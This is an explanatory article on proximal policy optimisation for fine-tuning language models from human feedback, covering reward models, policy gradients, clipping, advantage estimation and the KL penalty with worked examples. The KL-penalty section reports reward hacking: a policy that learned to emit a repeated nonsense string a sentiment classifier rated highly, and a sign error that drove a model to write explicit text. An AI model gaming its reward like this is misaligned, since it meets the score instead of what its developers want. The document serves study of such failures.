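# Proximal policy optimisation for aligning language and vision-language models

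## What does it mean to train a language model by reinforcement learning?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries out behaviour, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to get more reward in future. OpenAI researchers published it in 2017. It later became the usual way to fine-tune large language models on human judgements of their answers, and developers then applied it to models that also process images.

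A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, a computer draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it draws a special end marker. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This teaches it to write fluently, but predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Reinforcement learning is one way to train the model for the second task.

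### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning needs states, actions and rewards. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe the usual way to apply it to text generation, which is to treat generation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. The state s_t is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. The action a_t is the next token. The policy π, the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, is the language model itself. A robot's actions can have unpredictable results, but here the current state and action fully determine the next state, which is the old text with the new token added at the end.

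The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Red" as the first token, 0.8 to a full stop next, and 0.9 to the end marker after that, the answer "Red." has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

The reward is zero at every token except the last, where it is a single number R for the complete answer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models this way to summarise Reddit posts, with one score per summary and a discount factor of 1. (A discount factor below 1 makes distant rewards count for less.) Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that nearly everyone in the field uses a discount factor of 1 because the score applies to the whole answer, which leaves no principled reason to give its early tokens less credit.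 He adds that discounting may matter again for agents that call tools and browse the web, where the steps are separate decisions.

A single score at the end gives little information about what went wrong. A 300-token answer might score badly because of one wrong date, but the score doesn't show where the error is. Some researchers therefore treat the whole answer as one action with one reward, a set-up known as a bandit problem, in which every token gets the same share of credit or blame. PPO normally treats each token as a separate action and uses a second trained model, the critic, to estimate each token's share.

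A vision-language model adds an image encoder to the language model, so the state contains an image as well as text. The actions are still text tokens, but a good reward also has to reflect whether the answer fits the image.

### Three steps: imitate, compare, reinforce

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases its reward on people's judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that others copied. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors.

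1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to raise the probability of each token in them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward modelling. Contractors ranked between four and nine sampled answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which of two answers a contractor would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning. The SFT model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

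Stiennon and colleagues give a reason not to stop after the first step: imitation training doesn't distinguish important errors from unimportant ones. It penalises both an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym according to the probability the model gives the human's exact words. It also pushes the model towards every demonstration in the dataset, including the poor ones. Ouyang and colleagues observed a mismatch between imitation and answer quality in their SFT models. After one pass through the demonstrations, the models were already getting worse at predicting unseen ones, yet further passes kept improving the ratings people gave to their answers.

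There is also a practical reason. Qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct wording, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

The summarisation experiment gives some idea of how much the later steps add. Labellers preferred summaries by a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. Part of the difference came from length, because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training.

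To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number r. They then need a link between scores and choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

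P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training minimises the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

averaged over the pairs, which is the same as making the observed choices as probable as possible.

Liu and colleagues give a real pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the preferred answer 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability of the user's choice is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training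 would change the weights more. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the probability or the loss, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

The label doesn't show whether the user was rewarding the right name, the caution or the extra length. People also disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data about 70% of the time. That is close to the human figure, but it still means a policy learns from many wrong predictions.

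### Why a score calls for reinforcement learning

In imitation training, every position has a target token, and calculus gives the change in each weight that would make that token more probable. A preference identifies the better of two answers but doesn't show how to write an even better one. A reward model can score new answers, but training must then use the score to adjust the policy's weights, and calculus can't do this directly because the tokens are sampled. A small change in a weight might move a token's probability smoothly from 0.500 to 0.501, but the sampled token either stays the same or changes to a different one, so there is no slope to follow. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives this discreteness as the reason for using reinforcement learning.

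The average score over all possible answers varies smoothly with the weights, but it is impractical to compute exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^470 different answers of 100 tokens, so any practical method has to estimate the slope of the average from a small sample.

The need for a reward model is less obvious. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, and a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it was trained on. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that under idealised conditions, training with or without a separate reward model leads to the same policy. The main condition is that the reward models and the policies can represent equivalent sets of functions. In practice, training with a reward model had tended to work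 better, and the researchers tested several explanations on a summarisation task. The explanation that held up best was that judging text can be simpler than writing it. The pairs are enough to learn a fairly simple reward model, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that score well under that model. The researchers used DPO's loss for both methods to make the comparison fair, so the result supports using a reward model and fresh samples, but is not evidence for PPO in particular.

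### The policy gradient and its noise

Call the average reward J. For one prompt, J is the sum over all answers y of π(y) × R(y). Write ∇ for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to every weight in the network. The rewards do not depend on the weights, so ∇J is the sum of ∇π(y) × R(y). A standard identity, ∇π = π × ∇log π, turns this back into an average over answers that the policy itself would write. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, it also splits into tokens:

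∇J = average of [ R × Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) ]

This is the basic policy gradient. REINFORCE, the algorithm that follows it directly, dates from 1992. It samples some answers, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each answer's tokens in proportion to its score. The gradient uses R only as a number, so the judge doesn't have to be differentiable and could be a program. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) lists unit tests and exact-match checks among the rewards in use.

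The gradient estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one batch. The batch contains only a few randomly sampled answers, and each answer's score multiplies the gradients of hundreds of tokens, most of which had little effect on that score. Another source of noise is easy to remove. If all the rewards are positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, including the bad ones, and favours the better answers only by pushing them up more.

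For example, a policy with one adjustable weight might choose between answers A and B with probability 0.5 each. Raising the weight increases the log-probability of A at a rate of 0.5 and decreases that of B at the same rate. Answer A receives a reward of 3, and B receives 1.

| Amount subtracted from the reward | Update if A comes up | Update if B comes up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 | 0.5 |
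| 2 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | (−1) × (−0.5) = 0.5 | 0.5 |

With raw rewards, half of the updates go in the wrong direction. Subtracting the expected reward, 2, makes both draws give the same correct update. Adding 100 to both rewards would change the raw updates to 51.5 and −50.5, but their average would still be 0.5.

The number subtracted from the reward is called a baseline. Subtracting it does not change the average gradient, because probabilities always sum to 1 and so pushing up every answer in proportion to its probability has no net effect. The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the answer it is applied to. One common method breaks this rule by using the mean reward of a group of G answers, including the answer itself. Han and Hu show that this is harmless, because it multiplies the gradient by (G − 1)/G compared with averaging only the other answers, and the learning rate can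 offset that.

With a real model the noise never vanishes as it does in the table, but a baseline close to the expected reward removes a good deal of it. In the token-level view the natural choice is V(s), the reward the policy can expect from the text so far. If Q(s, a) is the expected reward once token a is in place, the advantage is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

or how much better the token turned out than was to be expected at that point. Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and the rest less so. PPO's critic is a trained estimate of V. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later relative of PPO, does without a critic and uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt.

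The formula also requires the answers to come from the current policy. After one update they are slightly out of date, and generating new ones is slow. PPO therefore uses a clipped loss, which lets it safely make several updates on the same batch of answers.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities describe what happens to the policy's probabilities during training. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

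H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

It is zero when one token has probability 1 and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) log [ π(a) / π_ref(a) ]

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, usually the SFT model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Suppose only three tokens are possible, and training has made the policy favour "yes" (with natural logarithms):

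| Token | Reference model | Policy | log(policy / reference) | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.470 | 0.376 |
| no | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.099 | −0.110 |
| perhaps | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.693 | −0.069 |

The contributions add up to a KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), of 0.197. Entropy has fallen from 1.03 to 0.64, where the maximum for three tokens is log 3 ≈ 1.10. Reversing the order of the two distributions gives a different value, KL(π_ref ‖ π) = 0.233. RLHF normally uses the first order, which averages over the policy's own choices. This is convenient because training already samples answers from the policy. For each sampled token, the software uses the log-ratio in the fourth column as an estimate of the divergence. A single estimate can be negative, as it is for "no", even though the true divergence never is.

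Ouyang and colleagues multiplied these log-ratios by a coefficient β and subtracted them from the reward, which penalises the policy for drifting away from the SFT model. This KL penalty compares the policy with a model that stays fixed for the whole run, whereas PPO's clipping compares it with the old policy, the version that wrote the current batch of answers and is only a few updates behind.

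## How does a PPO update work?

A language model has to run once for every token it writes, but a gradient step can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. Generating answers is therefore slow compared with training on them, so it is more efficient to take several steps on each batch, even though after the first step the answers come from an earlier version of the model. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to deal with this, and reported that repeating the ordinary policy gradient step on the same data often led to destructively large updates.

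### Reweighting old answers

Importance sampling is the standard correction for averaging over samples from the wrong distribution. It multiplies each sample by its probability under the distribution of interest, divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. For a token, this factor is the probability ratio

ρ_t = π(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

where π is the current policy and π_old is the old policy, which wrote the batch. A token that has gone from a probability of 0.10 to 0.13 has a ratio of 1.3. In practice, as Lambert describes, the software subtracts one log-probability from the other and exponentiates the result.

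In the earlier example, the policy chose between answer A, with a reward of 3, and answer B, with a reward of 1, at a probability of 0.5 each. If a gradient step raises the probability of A to 0.6, the average reward becomes 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. The old samples are half A and half B, but weighting them by the probability ratios, 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for A and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for B, gives the same average: 0.5 × 1.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 2.2.

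For answers of many tokens, the ratio corrects for the choice of the next token but not for the text before it. If the new policy would start its answers differently, the batch still contains only the old openings and gives no information about how to continue the new ones. So the batch is reliable only while the policy stays close to the version that generated it.

### Trust region policy optimisation

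Multiplying each token's ratio by its advantage and averaging over the batch gives the surrogate objective, a stand-in for the true average reward:

L = average of [ ρ_t × A_t ]

At the start of an update, when every ratio is 1, the gradient of the unclipped objective equals the ordinary policy gradient. But this objective does not limit how far the policy moves. If a token has a positive advantage, the objective keeps rising as the token's ratio rises, and a token that began with a probability of 0.01 can reach a ratio of 100.

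PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), dealt with this by setting a hard limit on each update. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, first proved how wrong the surrogate can be. The new policy's true performance can fall short of the surrogate's prediction by at most C times the largest KL divergence, over all states, between the old policy and the new one, where

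C = 4γ × A_max / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor and A_max is the largest absolute advantage. An update that raises the surrogate by more than this penalty is certain to improve the policy. However, the penalty is so large that only tiny steps meet this condition. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, for example, C is 39,600. Language models are usually trained with a discount factor of 1, which makes C infinite, so this particular guarantee no longer applies.

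The researchers found it hard to choose a smaller penalty coefficient that worked reliably, so they used a constraint:

maximise L, subject to average KL(π_old ‖ π) ≤ δ

In their robot experiments δ was 0.01. The constraint involves only the old policy, not the reference model.

To enforce the constraint, TRPO needs the curvature of the KL divergence as well as the gradient. This curvature is a matrix with one row and one column per network weight, so a network with a billion weights would need a matrix with 10^18 entries. TRPO avoids building the matrix by using the conjugate gradient algorithm, which needs only products of the matrix with a vector. About ten of these products were enough for each update, but each took roughly as much computation as a gradient, so in a naive implementation they would take up over 90% of the computation. Using only a tenth of the data for the products reduced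 their total computation to about that of one gradient. A line search then shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the constraint holds. Without this search, an occasional oversized step ruined the policy.

The extra arithmetic was therefore manageable, at least for networks of the size used in 2015, such as the Atari-playing network with 33,500 weights. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues objected more to TRPO's relative complexity. TRPO also did not work with networks that contain random noise, such as dropout, or that share weights between the policy and the critic.

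### The clipped objective

PPO keeps the surrogate but drops the constraint. It changes the objective so that moving a token's probability too far brings no further gain:

L_clip = average of min[ ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ]

The clip function leaves a ratio unchanged if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer endpoint. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues suggested ε = 0.2, which gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.2. OpenAI's teaching page *Proximal Policy Optimization* gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for ε.

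Inside the interval the two products are equal, and the token contributes an ordinary policy gradient. Outside it, there are four cases:

| Advantage | Ratio | The minimum equals | Does a gradient remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1 + ε | (1 + ε) A | No. The token is already more probable by the full allowance. |
| Positive | Below 1 − ε | ρ A | Yes. It raises the token's probability. |
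| Negative | Above 1 + ε | ρ A | Yes. It lowers the token's probability. |
| Negative | Below 1 − ε | (1 − ε) A | No. The token is already less probable by the full allowance. |

Where the table shows no gradient, the minimum is constant. Slightly changing the weights does not affect it, so the token has no influence on the next step.

The minimum preserves the gradient for tokens whose probability has moved in the wrong direction. Clipping alone would make the objective flat whenever the ratio is outside the clipping range. Suppose a token has a positive advantage but its ratio has fallen to 0.7, below that range. This can happen because all tokens share the same weights, so a change that helps one answer can make a good token in another less probable. Without the minimum, this token would have no gradient to raise its probability again. The minimum selects the unclipped product whenever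 that product is lower, which keeps the gradient both in this case and when a token with a negative advantage has become too probable. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Tan, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) states that a gradient remains if |ρ − 1| ≤ ε or (ρ − 1)A ≤ 0.

The minimum also makes the clipped objective a lower bound on the surrogate, because clipping can then reduce a token's contribution but never increase it. The objective limits how much one token can add, but not how much it can subtract. For example, a token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 5 contributes −5, and its gradient is five times as large as it would be at a ratio of 1, given the same gradient of the log-probability.

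*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the first gradient step on a new batch is the same with or without clipping, because all ratios start at 1. From the second step onwards, clipping can remove a token's own contribution to the gradient, but gradients from other tokens can still change that token's probability.

### Estimating the advantage

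PPO normally uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE) to turn the critic's predictions into an advantage for each token. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) introduced the formula.

If the predicted reward rises after a token, that token probably helped. The formula measures this with the temporal-difference residual:

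δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is the reward at token t. Without the KL penalty, it is zero except at the last token. V(s_t) is the critic's prediction before token t, and V(s_{t+1}) is its prediction after it. No reward can follow the end of an answer, so the value there is 0.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general rule that an episode cut short by a time limit still has value left in it, and that setting this value to zero corrupts the estimates near the cut. For language models, whether to use zero when an answer reaches a length limit depends on the purpose of the limit. Lambert's example code treats a cut-off answer as finished if the developers mean to penalise running over.

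With a perfect critic, δ_t would be a correct estimate of the advantage on average. A real critic makes mistakes, and δ_t inherits them. The alternative is to wait for the final reward and subtract V(s_t) from it. That estimate gives the right average gradient even with a bad critic, but it is noisy, because the final reward also depends on every token sampled later. In between are estimates that add up the rewards for k steps and then rely on the critic for the rest. GAE takes a weighted average of all of these, in which each further step of looking ahead gets λ times the weight of the one before. The sum simplifies to

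A_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

Setting λ = 0 leaves only δ_t, and setting λ = 1 gives the actual reward minus the critic's prediction.

Both γ and λ reduce noise by giving less weight to distant events, but γ also changes what the critic learns to predict. With γ = 0.99, the first token of a 300-token answer would get credit for only about 5% of the final score, even with a perfect critic. λ changes only how much the estimate depends on the critic, so a value below 1 adds no bias if the critic is accurate. Language-model training can therefore set γ to 1 and still use λ to control noise.

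Schulman, Moritz and colleagues tested different values of λ on simulated robots, using TRPO for the policy updates. For two-legged walking, values between 0.96 and 0.99 gave the best results, averaged over nine runs. Relying on the critic after a single step (λ = 0) caused too much bias and performed poorly. But when the robot had to stand up from lying down, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well, so the best setting depends on the task.

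With a value such as 0.95, the residual at the last token of a long answer has almost no effect on the first token's advantage. In a 300-token answer, its weight is 0.95^299, or about 0.0000002. The early tokens then get almost all of their credit through the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens, so the critic's accuracy is very important.

The critic learns by ordinary regression. Its loss is the squared error

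L_value = (V(s_t) − V_target)²

averaged over the tokens. The target can be the reward that actually followed, or the GAE advantage added to the critic's old prediction. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues tried both and noticed no difference in performance. They also stress the order of operations: the critic's predictions from before its update must go into the advantages. If the critic first fitted the new batch perfectly, every residual would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from it.

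OpenAI's original code also clips the critic's new prediction to within ε of the old one and trains the critic on the larger of the clipped and unclipped squared errors. Engstrom and colleagues list this among several changes that the PPO paper barely described or left out.

### A worked example

Take the answer "Red." again, with its three tokens: the word, the full stop and the end marker. The reward model gives it 1. Before each token the critic predicted 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. With γ = 1, the residuals are

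- "Red": 0 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1
- full stop: 0 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1
- end marker: 1 + 0 − 0.7 = 0.3

The advantages are easiest to compute from the last token to the first, since each one is the token's own residual plus λ times the next token's advantage. With λ = 0.95, the advantage is 0.3 for the end marker, 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.385 for the full stop, and 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.385 ≈ 0.466 for "Red".

| Token | Critic's prediction | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
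|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.466 | 0.5 |
| full stop | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.385 | 0.4 |
| end marker | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The answer did better than the critic predicted at every point, so all three tokens have positive advantages. Adding the advantages for λ = 0.95 to the old predictions gives the critic new targets of 0.966, 0.985 and 1.

Now suppose that a few gradient steps on this batch have raised the probability of "Red" from 0.5 to 0.65 and lowered that of the full stop from 0.8 to 0.56, while the end marker has stayed at 0.9. The ratios are 1.3, 0.7 and 1. With ε = 0.2:

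- For "Red", the unclipped product is 1.3 × 0.466 ≈ 0.605 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 0.466 ≈ 0.559. The minimum is the clipped one, so no gradient remains.
- For the full stop, the unclipped product is 0.7 × 0.385 ≈ 0.270 and the clipped one is 0.8 × 0.385 = 0.308. The minimum is the unclipped one, so the gradient remains and pushes the probability back up.
- For the end marker, both products are 0.3, and the ordinary gradient applies.

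The average of the three minimums is 0.376, slightly below the 0.384 at the start of the batch. By this measure, the steps so far have made this answer's tokens a little worse overall. The next step will mainly adjust the probabilities of the full stop and the end marker.

If the reward had been 0, the same critic would give advantages of −0.437, −0.565 and −0.7. These negative advantages would reverse the effect of the ratios. "Red", at 1.3, would keep its gradient because it has become more probable despite being part of a bad answer. The full stop, at 0.7, would lose its gradient because its probability has already fallen by more than the clipping range allows.

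### One full iteration

Applied to a language model, one iteration of PPO goes as follows:

1. Store the current policy's weights, or a copy of them, as the old policy. Sample an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. Record the probability of every sampled token under the old policy, and the critic's prediction before every token.
3. Score each answer with the reward model and place the score on the last token. RLHF also adds the KL penalty at this stage.
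4. Work backwards through each answer to compute the residuals, the advantages and the critic's targets. These numbers stay fixed for the rest of the iteration.
5. Split the batch into minibatches. For each one, run the current policy and critic over the stored text, compute the new ratios and predictions, and take a gradient step on the loss.
6. Go through the whole batch again, for a set number of passes. Some implementations, including OpenAI's teaching code, stop early if the average KL divergence from the old policy passes a threshold.
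7. Discard the batch. The updated policy becomes the old policy for the next one.

The amount of reuse varies widely. In their main robot experiments, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues collected 2,048 time steps, split them into minibatches of 64 and made ten passes, which gave 320 gradient steps per batch. For Atari games, they took 12 gradient steps per batch. Lambert says one to four is common for language models, so clipping can affect far fewer steps.

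Standard PPO ends each iteration by adopting the weights it has reached, a convention that is not always the best choice. Tan and colleagues tried moving a shorter or longer distance from the starting weights in the direction of the final ones. Compared with extensively tuned standard PPO, changing this distance improved results by 5–10% on two of three collections of control and game tasks, with no gain on the third.

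### The full loss

The 2017 paper combines three terms into one objective to maximise:

L_total = average of [ L_clip − c₁ L_value + c₂ S ]

S is the entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to keep trying different actions. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ weight the critic's error and the bonus, respectively. The researchers used c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.01 for Atari games. Most software minimises a loss, so its code reverses all the signs.

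A single combined objective is necessary when the policy and critic share weights, because each gradient step then changes both. If they are separate networks, each can be trained on its own loss, and c₁ is unnecessary. The robot experiments used separate networks and no entropy bonus, so the policy's objective was L_clip alone.

The reference model does not appear in this formula. PPO was designed for agents that start from random weights, with no earlier behaviour worth preserving. In RLHF, the KL penalty is usually part of the reward, so it affects the policy through the advantages.

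### The 2017 experiments

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested the clipped objective against the plain surrogate and against two versions that replaced clipping with a penalty on the KL distance from the old policy. One version kept the penalty's coefficient fixed. The other doubled the coefficient after an update that moved the policy more than 1.5 times a target distance, and halved it when the movement was less than the target divided by 1.5.

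The tests used seven simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop. Each version ran three times on each task, for a million time steps per run, using a small policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The researchers rescaled each task's scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, then averaged them over each version's 21 runs.

| Objective | Setting | Average score |
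|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | three targets, 0.003 to 0.03 | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | four coefficients, 0.3 to 10 | 0.62 to 0.72 |

The negative score came from one task, a running robot called half-cheetah, on which the unrestricted version did far worse than random. The experiment gives strong evidence that repeated steps at these settings need some restraint. The evidence that clipping works better than a KL penalty is weaker. Clipping had the highest score, but with ε = 0.3 it did worse than the best adaptive penalty, and the paper reports no error bars for these averages.

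In the researchers' tests, PPO beat TRPO and several other algorithms on almost all of the seven robot tasks. On 49 Atari games, PPO tended to learn faster than ACER, a more complicated method, but finished highest less often. PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 games, against 18 for ACER and one for A2C, a simpler actor-critic method. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER had the highest average in 28 games and PPO in 19.

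Later work cast doubt on clipping as the reason for these results. Engstrom and colleagues separated PPO's main algorithm from the extra features in OpenAI's code, such as reward scaling and a gradually falling learning rate. They trained at least 80 agents for each estimate on three robot tasks:

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
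| PPO without the extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with extras but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with PPO's extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The extras made more difference than the choice between PPO and TRPO. Removing clipping lowered performance considerably on Walker2d but little or not at all on the other two tasks. This seems to conflict with the score of −0.39 from 2017, but the step sizes may explain much of the gap. The 2017 comparison used one learning rate for every version, whereas Engstrom and colleagues tuned it separately for each. The best rates without clipping were about five to seven times lower than those for standard PPO. They also tuned the extras for the unclipped version but not for the standard one. Careful tuning appears to be able to replace clipping on some tasks, and clipping appears to make larger steps usable.

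Another large study from the same year, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), was more favourable to PPO's loss. It compared the loss with several alternatives, including the plain policy gradient, while also varying the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. PPO's loss did best on four of five simulated robot tasks and was among the best on the fifth. With each loss at its own best settings, PPO's still led on the two hardest tasks and did about as well as some of the others on the remaining three.

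## What do the KL penalty and the entropy bonus do?

PPO's clipping limits each update, but small changes can accumulate over many updates. If a token starts with a probability of 0.10 and each of ten batches multiplies it by 1.2, the upper end of the usual clipping range, its probability ends at 0.62 though no update leaves the range. The KL penalty in RLHF limits this total drift because it compares the policy with a reference model that never changes. By the tenth batch, the log-ratio for this token would be log 6.2 ≈ 1.8, and the penalty for sampling it would have grown with every batch.

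TRPO's KL constraint, by contrast, limits a single update, as clipping does. An algorithm can have either kind of limit without the other. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed A*-PO, a method with a reference penalty and no clipping. After training 7-billion-parameter models on maths problems, they measured a divergence from the reference model of 0.133 for PPO and 0.078 for A*-PO, so at least in this case the model stayed close to its starting point without clipping. Accuracy on a test of 500 competition problems was 74.4% for PPO and 76.2% for A*-PO.

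### A deduction from the reward

With the KL penalty included, the reward for token t is

r_t = −β log [ π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ]

and the last token also receives the reward model's score R. Here π is the version of the policy that wrote the answer, so the penalty is a fixed number by the time the gradient steps begin.

Take the answer "Red." from the earlier examples, with a score of 1 and β = 0.1:

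| Token | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio | Reward for the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.916 | −0.092 |
| full stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| end marker | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.054 | 1 + 0.005 = 1.005 |

The rewards add up to 0.914. The end marker gets a small bonus because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. With the same critic as before (predictions of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7) and λ = 0.95, the advantage of "Red" falls by about a fifth, from 0.466 to 0.379. PPO still raises the token's probability, but less strongly.

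β sets the exchange rate between score and distance. At β = 0.1, one point of reward pays for making an answer e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as it was under the reference model.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the KL penalty to GPT-2 and gave three reasons for it. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it keeps them similar to the text the reward model was trained on, although that protection has limits. In their story-continuation tasks, it also helped define the task, because the labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

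In one experiment, a policy was trained without the KL penalty to continue excerpts from novels. The reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive a passage sounded. The policy learned to continue three unrelated excerpts with the same string, which began "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive on average.

The penalty keeps text fluent, but it does not ensure that the content is good. In the same project, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward while training still favoured natural language. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write only that, in fluent English, whatever the prompt.

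### Adjusting β during the run

A fixed β does not guarantee a fixed distance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β automatically:

error = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

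For positive-sounding continuations, the target was 10 nats per answer. A nat is the unit of entropy and KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. If the measured divergence is 15, the relative error is 0.5, the clip reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that maximum rate, β doubles after 35 adjustments, which is slow but manageable in a run of about 2,000 batches. For summaries, the researchers kept β fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

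### The best possible policy under the penalty

For a given prompt, the penalised objective has an exact solution. The quantity to maximise over all policies π is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where y runs over complete answers. Now define a new distribution by multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescaling them to sum to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

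Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy and β log Z is the highest value any policy can reach. Direct preference optimisation starts from this formula.

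The following table shows the solution for a prompt with three possible answers, two of them equally good:

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | π*, β = 1 | π*, β = 0.5 | π*, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.119 | below 0.001 |
| no | 1 | 0.3 | 0.439 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| perhaps | 1 | 0.2 | 0.292 | 0.352 | 0.400 |

A smaller β moves more probability to the rewarded answers, but "no" and "perhaps" keep the 3:2 proportion they had in the reference model. If β were exactly zero, any split between the two would score equally well, including giving one of them a probability of 1. Under the formula, an answer with zero probability in the reference model can never gain any, however high its reward.

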